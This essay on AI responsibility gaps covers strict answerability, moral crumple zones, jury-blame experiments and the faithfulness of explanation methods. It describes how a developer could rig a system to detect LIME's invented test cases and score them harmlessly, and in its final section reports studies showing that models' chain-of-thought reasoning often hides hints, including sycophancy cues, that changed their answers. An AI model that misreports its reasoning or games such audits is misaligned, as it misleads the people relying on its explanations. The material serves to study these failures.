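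But practices can also go wrong. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if everyone began to blame them, and experiments suggest that people are willing to blame robots. Philosophers who start from practices usually answer that a response must be fitting as well as common. They then face the knowledge condition again, because they must say whether resentment fits a radiologist who could not have known that the system was wrong.

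According to Oimann and Tollon's summary, Peter Königs suggests that the difficulty is finding out how responsible each person is, not that nobody is responsible. An inquiry might be unable to establish whether the radiologist overlooked a warning sign, whether the hospital tested the system on its own patients, or whether the maker knew the system did badly on such tumours. If Königs is right, explanations and good records matter mainly as evidence for the inquiry.

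Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether responsibility gaps exist, but they reject the idea that people could solve the problem by making systems transparent and identifying every link between cause and effect. Their objection seems right about explanations given after a harm, since a complete causal history of the misdiagnosis would not by itself show who should answer for it. It is less convincing about explanations given beforehand, because one that reaches the radiologist in time changes what he knows, and so may change whether he meets the conditions for responsibility.

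### Taking responsibility by declaring it

If nobody is responsible for the patient's death, someone may still be able to take responsibility for it. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener returns to an idea from a 2022 paper, that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they are. This would be a "normative power", the ability to change people's rights and duties by communicating the intention to do so, as people do when they promise or consent.

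Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. The 2022 argument against them is that blame requires fault. A commander who is at fault deserves blame whether or not she has accepted it, and accepting blame cannot make her deserve it if she is not at fault.

The radiologist can become answerable, however, by saying "I take responsibility for this". Part of the value of a promise is that it gives the recipient a claim, which they can insist on or waive. People who have suffered harm have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, an apology and further help, and an explanation offered only out of kindness would not satisfy it. The radiologist's statement would give the family such a claim. The same words from a stranger would not, because only people involved in developing or using the system can respond meaningfully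 to the harm.

The family must then rely on someone being willing to come forward. One remedy is to make answerability a condition of certain jobs. A hospital could require anyone who becomes head of radiology to agree to answer for errors involving the department's software.

### Answering without fault

Many people doubt that anyone can create responsibility out of nothing. In a later paper, Kiener avoids this problem by arguing that answerability existed from the start. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because it requires no fault. The person also doesn't need to have foreseen the harm.

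This view draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he acknowledge his part in it, say what happened from his point of view and assure them that he took care.

Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something does not disappear when a person fails to do it. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but fails to take them, he has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone. He took every precaution but still hit someone, and the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

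David Shoemaker disagrees, because on his theory people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. One could also explain the driver's duty as a new duty of compassion that does not make him responsible for the death. Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive and offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver owes. Strict answerability does explain why the driver's duty differs from a bystander's. A bystander should be kind to the parents, but they cannot demand that she account for the accident.

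The radiologist meets both conditions. His advice contributed to the patient's death, and doctors have an obligation to guard against missed cancers. So he is answerable even though he couldn't have known the system was wrong.

Many other people meet the conditions too. Kiener imagines Carol, whose software makes a car speed up when its sensors detect clear road, and Dan, who has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility with others does not reduce anyone's own. With real systems, the engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users may all be answerable. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance",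 in contrast to a responsibility gap.

Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs divides responsibility differently. He thinks a data scientist might be accountable for a bias in a system but not for its entire output, as Rigley (2022) explains in *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*. His view is compatible with Kiener's if Heinrichs is describing what each person did wrong and Kiener is describing the harm each person must answer for.

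Kiener argues that when so many people are responsible, nobody can hold them all to account in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Someone who volunteers to take responsibility solves this by giving others permission to turn to her. But choosing whom to approach is less arbitrary than this suggests, because Kiener also thinks that people who contributed more can have a stronger duty to answer, and that it can be appropriate to approach them first. The family therefore has a good reason to start with the radiologist and the hospital rather than a junior tester.

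### Why the makers should step forward

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, asks why computing professionals in particular should take responsibility for systems whose behaviour they could not predict. A common answer is that they are in the best position to prevent harm. Goetze replies that this does not show they are morally responsible for the harm, so they may feel unfairly treated.

Goetze compares developers to parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up, even though they may have done nothing wrong. If they only scolded the child, as a diner at the next table might, they would have failed to grasp something about being a parent. Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement" and argues that a similar one links developers to the systems they create. It gives developers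 a duty to take responsibility without making them blameworthy, and can also entitle them to some credit when a system does good.

The comparison with parents works best for people who shape a system as a whole. Parents raise a child for years, whereas an engineer may have written one small component and never heard of the hospital that uses it. It is easier to see a company as entangled with its product than to see each of its employees that way.

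### Dividing the work in a hospital

Lang and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among the people and organisations involved, each of whom would voluntarily accept a share. They identify four tasks that a black box makes hard to carry out:

- anticipating when and for whom the system will fail
- explaining its advice to patients and families
- accounting for past harm and making up for it
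- preventing the same error from happening again

They assign the first and last to the system's developers, who are usually responsible for finding and fixing defects, and the other two to the hospital and its clinicians.

To explain why blameless people should accept this responsibility, Lang and colleagues borrow Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which a person must choose between doing more than duty requires and doing something wrong for which nobody could blame her. They think refusing would be wrong because everyone involved chose to use a system that they knew would leave them with incomplete knowledge. The system's benefits do not cancel the foreseeable drawbacks of choosing it, even though working without it would also leave them with incomplete knowledge, since human judgement has its own biases and limits.

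Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily did something that made the later situation uncontrollable and who expected to benefit personally from doing it. Gong holds that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person. Whether this is true depends on how broadly "personal benefit" is defined. A company that sells the system clearly qualifies, but a public hospital that adopts it only to help patients may not.

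The proposals give the radiologist, his hospital and the maker different instructions:

| Proposal | Radiologist | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over risk | Defend his decision to defer | Defend its decision to use the system | Defend releasing it with its error rate |
| Strict answerability | Acknowledge his part and account for the care he took | Account for how it chose and supervised the system | Account for design and testing |
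| Moral entanglement | No special duty as a user | No special duty as a user | Take responsibility for the harm |
| Shared responsibility | Apologise and explain his decision | Help to cover the family's losses | Study the error and improve the system |
| Prior control and benefit | Come last if he had no say in adopting the system | Come first if it expected to gain | Come first if it expected to profit |

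The parties can begin all of these tasks without an explanation of the diagnosis, but some are hard to finish without one. Kiener says that answerability is "not identical to explainability", and that when the facts are clear a short answer may do, such as that the person did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. The radiologist could give that answer. Lang and colleagues suggest he tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that he is sorry he failed in his duty to protect her health. Neither answer explains why the system classified the tumour as benign. Lang and colleagues also give clinicians the task of explaining the system's advice, and the apology they suggest doesn't do that.

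Preventing a repeat is harder still. Lang and colleagues mention a New York hospital that introduced a new discharge policy with additional checklists after it sent home a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards. People can write a useful checklist if they know which step failed. But Lang and colleagues concede that nobody can determine why a black box misread a particular scan or instruct it not to misread similar ones. Its maker can retrain it on the error and test it on more tumours of the same kind, but an explanation would help to identify those tumours.

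### Gaps worth keeping

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which important values conflict and every option involves a serious moral loss. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed. The doctor who chooses between them may carry the burden for years. She could pretend that the choice was easy, or pass it and its burden to a colleague. She could also face the choice and accept responsibility for it, which Danaher calls "responsibilisation", a term Lang and colleagues adopted for their own proposal. Delegating the choice to a machine reduces the burden, because a machine does not suffer from having chosen. But people gain this relief only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

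As Di Nucci's dartboard suggests, someone has to decide how the machine should weigh a patient's age against her chance of survival, and that person makes much of the tragic choice in advance. Danaher could reply that setting a general rule is easier to bear than choosing between two people at the bedside. Even so, the burden would return to the doctor if she had to read an explanation and approve each choice.

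The argument does not apply to the radiologist. Lang and colleagues point out that his choice was not itself tragic, although its outcome was. He had to judge whether a tumour was malignant, which has a right answer, and saving this patient did not require another to lose out. He also made the final decision himself.

Lang and colleagues cite a more general argument for tolerating gaps. Writing about military AI, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that people can tolerate a responsibility gap if the technology's overall benefits are great enough. Christian List, by contrast, argues that people should accept new forms of AI only if they can fill the gaps. If a diagnostic system would save many lives, List's condition could prevent many of them from being saved unless the gap is fairly easy to fill. Strict answerability makes it easier to fill because it requires only people who will answer,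 not people who understood every output.

### Whether this is fair

Lang and colleagues consider the objection that their proposal puts the radiologist in a double bind. If the system is accurate enough, he ought to follow it, but he must then bear the consequences when it is wrong. They reply that nobody should bear the consequences alone, and that everyone involved knew, or should have known, that the system would sometimes fail. This reply works better for the maker and the hospital, which chose to build and buy the system, than for the radiologist, who may have had no part in the decision to install it.

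How unfair it is also depends on what he has to do. It would be unjust to punish him for something he couldn't have known, but it is not obviously unjust to expect him to meet the family and tell them what happened. People accept such burdens in many jobs. Kiener therefore denies that strict answerability is the same as strict liability. Under strict liability, a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful she was, whereas someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care.

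That distinction is clear in theory but may be hard to maintain in practice, because a patient's family might treat an apology as an admission of negligence and sue. Lang and colleagues answer that if the system reduces errors overall, doctors should also face fewer claims overall, but this does little to help a doctor who is sued after apologizing. They also suggest that a hospital help cover a family's losses even if there was no malpractice, which is very close to liability without fault. That may be sensible for an institution, which can insure itself and spread the cost, but it would be much harsher to ask the same of the radiologist.

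Kiener also thinks a good system of answerability would leave little need for blame, except where an inquiry finds that someone was at fault. That might have satisfied the radiologist's patient, but it might not satisfy April, who wants someone to resent for the discrimination. Strict answerability gives her many people to question, but it cannot make any of them blameworthy.

*Meaningful Responsibilisation* argues that physicians can fairly take on responsibility for AI only if they have the "epistemic standing" to fulfil their duties, and if strict legal and moral standards define those duties and their limits in each specialty. Otherwise hospitals may make scapegoats of their staff. The first condition makes responsibility depend on knowledge again, though that knowledge need not come from an explanation of each output. The radiologist could fairly answer for deferring to the system if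 he knew how often it missed tumours like this one, and had the time and authority to order a biopsy when he still had doubts.

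## The view that explanations shift blame onto the wrong people

Explanations could make scapegoating easier. A radiologist who received a reason with each diagnosis can no longer say that he had no way to judge the advice, even if the reason told him very little. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, that post-hoc explanations may lead people to blame the system itself or the person it harmed. Supporters of explainability hope instead that it will help people trace responsibility back to the humans behind a system.

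Their argument is about whom people *do* blame, whereas Baum and colleagues asked who *deserves* blame. People can blame the innocent or overlook the guilty, so evidence about one question doesn't settle the other. Misplaced blame still has practical effects, because jurors decide who pays and public opinion influences how governments regulate new technology.

### How explanations could mislead people

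Lima and colleagues begin with T. M. Scanlon's account of blame. On this account, people blame someone when they judge that her reasons for acting show an attitude that damages her relationship with others, and they change their own attitude to her in response. A hiring system that outputs "rejected for lack of experience" seems to have acted for a reason, so it may look like something people can blame. Explanations may also make a system seem more capable than it is, and people tend to blame an agent more if they think it could have prevented the harm. Lima and colleagues say they are not claiming that explainability alone affects blame. People already blame systems that don't explain their decisions, and explanations may add to this.

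Explanations may also give the false impression that affected people have control over decisions. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she had too little collateral. She now seems to know what to do, so if the bank refuses her again, people may blame her. But she may have no more collateral to offer, and she had no say in whether collateral should count. If the explanation is inaccurate, she has even less control. She would deserve blame only for something she could have changed, such as a wrong figure that the explanation revealed and she didn't report.

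Designers can exploit both effects because they choose what the explanations contain. A company can present a harmful decision as the system's own, which Alan Rubel and colleagues call "agency laundering". It can also point out that the applicant knew what to improve. Lima and colleagues also warn that companies may offer explanations as a voluntary ethical measure to avoid stricter regulation. In US employment law, a worker who alleges intentional discrimination has to prove it. An explanation may seem to equip her to do so, although she cannot inspect the system that produced it.

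### The moral crumple zone

Lima and colleagues say less about the decision-maker, but they note that, because she is closest to the harm, she may absorb blame that belongs to designers. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology by absorbing the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over the system. Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France flight. The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the backup driver of a self-driving Uber.

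In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the car failed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which ABC15 reported carried at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

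Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching the road. But they also concluded that Uber had made its tests riskier by deactivating the car's automatic emergency braking and relying on the backup driver to intervene, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Vasquez probably deserved some blame, but she was still a moral crumple zone because she alone faced criminal charges for a death that Uber's decisions had made more likely.

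Suppose the car had also displayed an explanation of what its sensors were detecting. If Vasquez had had time to read it and brake, she would have deserved more blame for not doing so. If the explanation had appeared only in the last half-second, it would have given her no extra control, but a prosecutor could still have told a jury that the car had warned her.

Judges who use software to assess defendants may face a similar problem. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* argues that a judge who departs from the software's output has to justify doing so and risks taking the blame alone. Explanations often give her technical details but not legal reasons that another court could review. The court system can then cite the explanations as proof of accountability, while the judge still risks being blamed.

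### Experiments on explanations and blame

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments with a total of 1,153 participants to test whether explanations change whom people blame. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI system rejected Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. Some got no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. They rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

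In the other two experiments, a hospital's system gave Taylor low priority in the emergency room. In some versions a doctor eventually treated her, and in others she died while waiting. The third experiment also included explanations based on race, which doctors could lawfully consider when treating kidney disease.

Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the system, the developer or the organisation using it. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, somewhat less, for the organisation, but not for the system. In the hiring experiment, the type of explanation accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the company. Participants who thought it made sense to blame a machine also blamed the developer slightly more than others did, rather than less.

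These results count against the prediction that explanations make people blame the system. They don't show whether explanations make people blame the affected person, because participants didn't rate Taylor's share of the blame. The explanations were very short, and the system made the decision without a human in the loop. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake, so the result may depend on the situation.

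Developers may well have deserved the extra blame. Participants who saw the discriminatory explanation learned of a wrong that the others had no reason to suspect, much as April could learn from an explanation why the system ranked her last. This also narrows the worry about designers. A company seems to gain little by adding a harmless explanation to an opaque system, but it could avoid a lot of blame by replacing a candid explanation with a harmless one.

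### Where the blame goes when nobody can blame the system

People sometimes blame an AI system more than its user. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a case in which an AI system had itself chosen a harmful way to reach a goal. On average, they gave the system a blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. But a system can't pay compensation, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies.

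Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what people do with this blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company offering the AI system and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the system some fault in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, leaving the system out.

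One participant originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. Without the system, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The victim's share more than doubled, although the victim's conduct had not changed.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and how common it is depends on who should take on the system's share of the blame. If the company should take on all of it, blame leaked to the victim or user in 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the system. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence of a mistake, because American courts often divide a bankrupt defendant's share proportionally. Even the lower figure may include cases where participants simply changed their minds, since the experiment had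 no comparison group that divided the fault again with the system still included.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that people blame systems because they see them as agents. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves were at most slightly more likely to blame the systems in these cases. However, the experiment is weak evidence about explanations because the researchers did not vary whether the system gave any.

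### Whom jurors blame when a doctor follows or rejects advice

In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The average ratings were as follows:

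| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave standard dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave large dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave standard dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave large dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who chose the large dose against advice. That seems fair, because neither ordinary practice nor the system supported her choice. But both American samples and the German doctors thought the same dose more reasonable when the system had recommended it. Following advice can therefore protect a doctor from blame, the opposite of what happens in a moral crumple zone. Whether she deserves this protection depends on how good her evidence was that the system could be trusted with such an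 unusual dose.

Advice from a person may shift slightly more responsibility away from the decision-maker than advice from a machine. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked participants to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to act generously, participants gave human advisers an average responsibility score of 37.5 and AI advisers about 35. But they did not punish decision-makers less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's.

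Rejecting an AI system's advice can increase a doctor's legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in the journal NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did so when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. When the system had found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

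Part of this increase may be deserved. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but when the system flagged the scan, he also dismissed a warning. How much blame he deserves for that depends on how often the system raises false alarms, because a doctor has less reason to act on a warning that is usually wrong.

Some participants also learned the system's error rates. When both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleeding, telling people how often the system's "normal" results were wrong reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict a system if they know it makes mistakes. Knowing a system's error rates can therefore help jurors judge whether a doctor acted reasonably, even if nobody explains the output.

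Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up with 282 participants, in which the system always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants found him at fault if he had read the scan only after seeing the system's result, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. The extra reading is some evidence of care, so the difference may again reflect how much blame he deserved. But Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong push radiologists towards agreeing with it, which leads to unnecessary tests for patients.

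None of these studies of doctors varied whether the doctor received an explanation. If the system had marked the exact spot where it detected bleeding, jurors would probably have blamed the radiologist more for missing it. They would also have had a better reason to blame him, because he could have checked that spot again.

### Clearer roles or fewer explanations

Withholding explanations would not prevent misplaced blame. Vasquez faced charges although her case did not depend on any explanation from the car, and many of the mock jurors shifted blame to the victim without receiving one. Withholding explanations would also remove evidence like the gender-based reason that led people to blame the developer for Taylor's rejection. Lima and colleagues themselves think responsible use of these systems requires explainability. In their 2022 paper, they recommend that designers decide at the start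 whether a system needs explanations, prefer models that people can read directly, and test explanations on the people who will receive them. They also want the law to assign the duties of designers, users and affected people before anything goes wrong.

Courts could treat an AI system like an employee and add its share of the fault to the company's, so the victim would not bear the AI's share. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania employment case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. A 2026 Colorado law takes a different approach, dividing fault between developers and the organisations using their systems when automated decisions lead to certain discrimination claims.

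However, a clear role can be unfair. Uber gave Vasquez the clear role of watching the road and intervening, which made it easy to blame her for the whole failure. The company's own duties, such as keeping the emergency braking switched on, needed to be just as clear.

Doctors can also protect themselves by keeping records. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review recommends that clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected a system's advice, with a reason beyond the fact that the system gave it. Jurors already know the patient was harmed, so a note written beforehand helps them judge the doctor by what she knew at the time.

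## Whether explanations report what moved the system

An explanation can provide the benefits Baum and colleagues hope for only if it accurately reports why the system produced its output. If the system marked April down for her postcode but the explanation mentions only her experience, Herbert doesn't learn about the discrimination, and the explanation gives him a respectable reason to go along with it. Whether an explanation is faithful depends partly on the method used to generate it.

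### A hiring score worked by hand

Suppose April's application goes through a much simpler system, which scores applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × years of experience + grade − 3 × postcode flag

The flag is 1 for applicants from certain neighbourhoods and 0 for everyone else. Applicants need at least 20 points to pass. April has six years of experience, a grade of 9 and a flagged postcode, so she scores 12 + 9 − 3 = 18 and fails.

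One common kind of explanation, feature attribution, starts from a baseline and divides the difference between the baseline and the actual output among the inputs. Here the baseline is the average applicant, who scores 16.4, so there are 1.6 points to divide. Many attribution methods use a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from the average score, fills in April's details one at a time and records how much each changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order (six, with three inputs) and averages the results. In this formula the order makes no difference, because the inputs simply add up. Each input contributes its weight times the difference between April's value and the average:

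| Input | Weight | April | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 2 | 6 | 5 | +2 |
| Grade | 1 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Postcode flag | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | −2.4 |
| Score | | 18 | 16.4 | +1.6 |

The other common kind is the counterfactual explanation, which here is that without the postcode flag, April would have scored 21 and passed.

Herbert can see from the attribution that April's experience and grade are both above average and that her postcode lowered her score by more than either of them raised it. The attribution doesn't show whether the postcode decided the outcome. He might try to work this out by adding 2.4 back to her score, which gives 20.4. The right figure is 21, because the 2.4 is measured against the average applicant, who also loses 0.6 points to the flag. With a pass mark of 20.5, he would wrongly conclude that April would have failed anyway.

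The counterfactual explanation answers that question directly, but others are just as true. With one more year of experience, April would have scored 20 and passed. A company could truthfully tell her only this and never mention her postcode. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn that such explanations give decision-makers "unchecked power" over what people learn. They also point out that a change in a model's inputs may not correspond to anything a person can do. April can change her postcode only by moving house, which may mean leaving the job that was giving her experience. More counterfactuals would help, but a few would let anyone work out the formula, which companies often want to keep secret.

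### Why real systems are harder to explain

In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others. Suppose another system would give April 22 points but deducts six from anyone with both a flagged postcode and a career break. April has both, so she scores 16. A Shapley attribution that compares her with an applicant who has neither gives −3 to each, because it averages over the two orders in which they can be added, and whichever is added second triggers the whole penalty. Herbert might add back three points for the postcode, get 19 and decide that the postcode made no difference to the outcome, but April would have scored 22 without it.

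So an attribution and a counterfactual can lead Herbert to different conclusions even when both are correct. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a Shapley attribution matches a measure of how often each input appears in counterfactuals. Outside those conditions, the two may not agree.

Inputs that tend to occur together cause a different problem. Suppose, under the original formula, that everyone with a flagged postcode went to one particular college and nobody else did. The system receives the college but ignores it. To measure what the postcode contributes, an attribution method has to fill in the details it has not yet revealed, which it can reasonably do in two ways. If it draws them from all applicants, it gives −2.4 to the postcode and nothing to the college. If it draws them only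 from applicants who share the details revealed so far, the college shows whether the postcode is flagged, so each gets −1.2.

Drawing from all applicants shows what the formula does, as a faithful explanation should. Drawing from similar applicants shows which facts carry information about the score. That could be more useful to someone investigating whether the system disadvantages graduates of that college, but it could also convince Herbert that the system uses the college when it does not. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named conflicts between explanation methods "the disagreement problem". A company that can choose among conflicting methods can get an explanation it likes without making anything up.

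A dishonest developer could go further and exploit the invented cases that some explanation methods use. Filling in details from all applicants creates people who cannot exist, such as someone with a flagged postcode who went to a different college. LIME, another widely used method, also relies on invented cases. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the system and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. A developer could therefore build a system that penalises real applicants for their postcodes but recognises invented applications and scores them by a harmless rule, which the explanation would then describe.

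*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues the claim in its title. In an adversarial context, the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests, such as a company that fears a lawsuit and an applicant it rejected. Herbert is in a better position if his employer wants to know about bias, but the employer may be relying on an explanation tool from the system's vendor.

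### Readable models and useful simplifications

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because if it did, people could use it in place of the black box. So it must sometimes be wrong, and nobody can be sure when. Rudin also denies that readable models are always less accurate, since decision trees and simple formulas do about as well as neural networks on many tasks. With the hiring formula, Herbert would need no explanation method, because he could see the −3 next to the postcode flag and ask who put it there.

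*Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* agrees that readable models seem best at avoiding responsibility gaps, because a clinician can "think along" with the algorithm. This works only if the developer does not withhold the details as intellectual property. But hospitals that used only readable models would give up neural networks that are sometimes more accurate. The loss of accuracy is probably small when the data are a short table of facts about a borrower, and large when they are scans or free text.

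Readability also depends on the reader. A formula with 200 small weights is open to inspection, but few managers could say how it affects a particular applicant. And Herbert might read "distance from the office" without realising that it stands in for race, which is the kind of hidden proxy Robbins worried about.

Some philosophers defend post-hoc explanations by comparing them to idealised models in science. Physicists often treat gas molecules as points that do not attract one another. This assumption is false, but it helps people understand how a gas behaves when compressed. Similarly, a post-hoc explanation can help people understand a black box even though it uses a different calculation and sometimes gives a different answer. On this view, Rudin is right that post-hoc explanations are inaccurate but wrong to infer that they fail to explain.

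The comparison answers the objection that such explanations are inherently fake, but whether a particular simplification is harmless depends on what it leaves out. Suppose a fifth of applicants have flagged postcodes, and a developer explains the hiring system with the simpler formula "2 × years of experience + grade". The developer could truthfully report that the formula agrees with the system far more than 80% of the time, because it gives the right verdict for everyone without a flag and for flagged applicants whose result the penalty doesn't change. It is wrong only about the people the penalty keeps out, who are the flagged applicants with at least 20 but fewer than 23 points before the penalty. Physicists know roughly when their simple model of a gas breaks down. Herbert would need to know the same about his explanation, and he can't learn it from an overall accuracy figure.

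### What a faithful explanation can still leave out

Even an accurate explanation of one output may not give people the knowledge that responsibility requires. Matthias's responsibility gap arose because nobody could predict what a learning machine would do next. Herbert can learn something about April from an explanation of her score, but if inputs interact, he may learn little about the next applicant. That may be enough for Herbert, who decides one case at a time, but it is not enough for the manager deciding whether to buy the system, who must foresee how it will treat thousands of people.

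A summary of the system's overall behaviour would suit the manager better, but one short enough to read has to leave out exceptions, and an unforeseen harm is often an exception. A post-hoc explanation also comes too late to help her foresee that harm, because the system has to run before there is an output to explain. She can produce explanations for trial cases before she buys the system, but only for cases she thinks to try.

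These methods also don't show whether an input *should* count. The postcode's contribution would be −2.4 whether it is a crude proxy for race or a fair measure of whether someone can reach a night shift on time. Herbert must judge that himself or ask the people who chose the inputs.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* holds that avoiding responsibility gaps often depends on whether a person can access the system's reasons and understand its recommendation. But it quotes Filippo Santoni de Sio, who thinks explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing these gaps. The two positions are compatible if "often" means that an explanation is the most practical source of the knowledge a person needs, but not the only one.

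### Reasons that language models write

A language model that ranks applicants can also write reasons for its ranking without a separate explanation method, and these read much like a colleague's memo. But the model generates the reasons like any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. Nothing in that process ensures that the reasons match what produced the ranking.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more promising than reasons written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. Researchers test its faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges this. Herbert could run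 a similar test by asking for a ranking, then asking again after mentioning that his boss likes one of the candidates.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

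Training method predicted a model's score better than model size did. The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and sycophancy hints, which invite a model to agree with someone's opinion, 53.9% of the time. The low figure for sycophancy is a problem for Herbert, because people who ask for advice often reveal what they hope to hear.

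These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions also differ from hiring decisions, where a bias learned in training is harder to identify than a planted hint. The tests show that a model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer, and that this happens much more often with some models than others, but they do not measure how often it happens in any particular employer's system.

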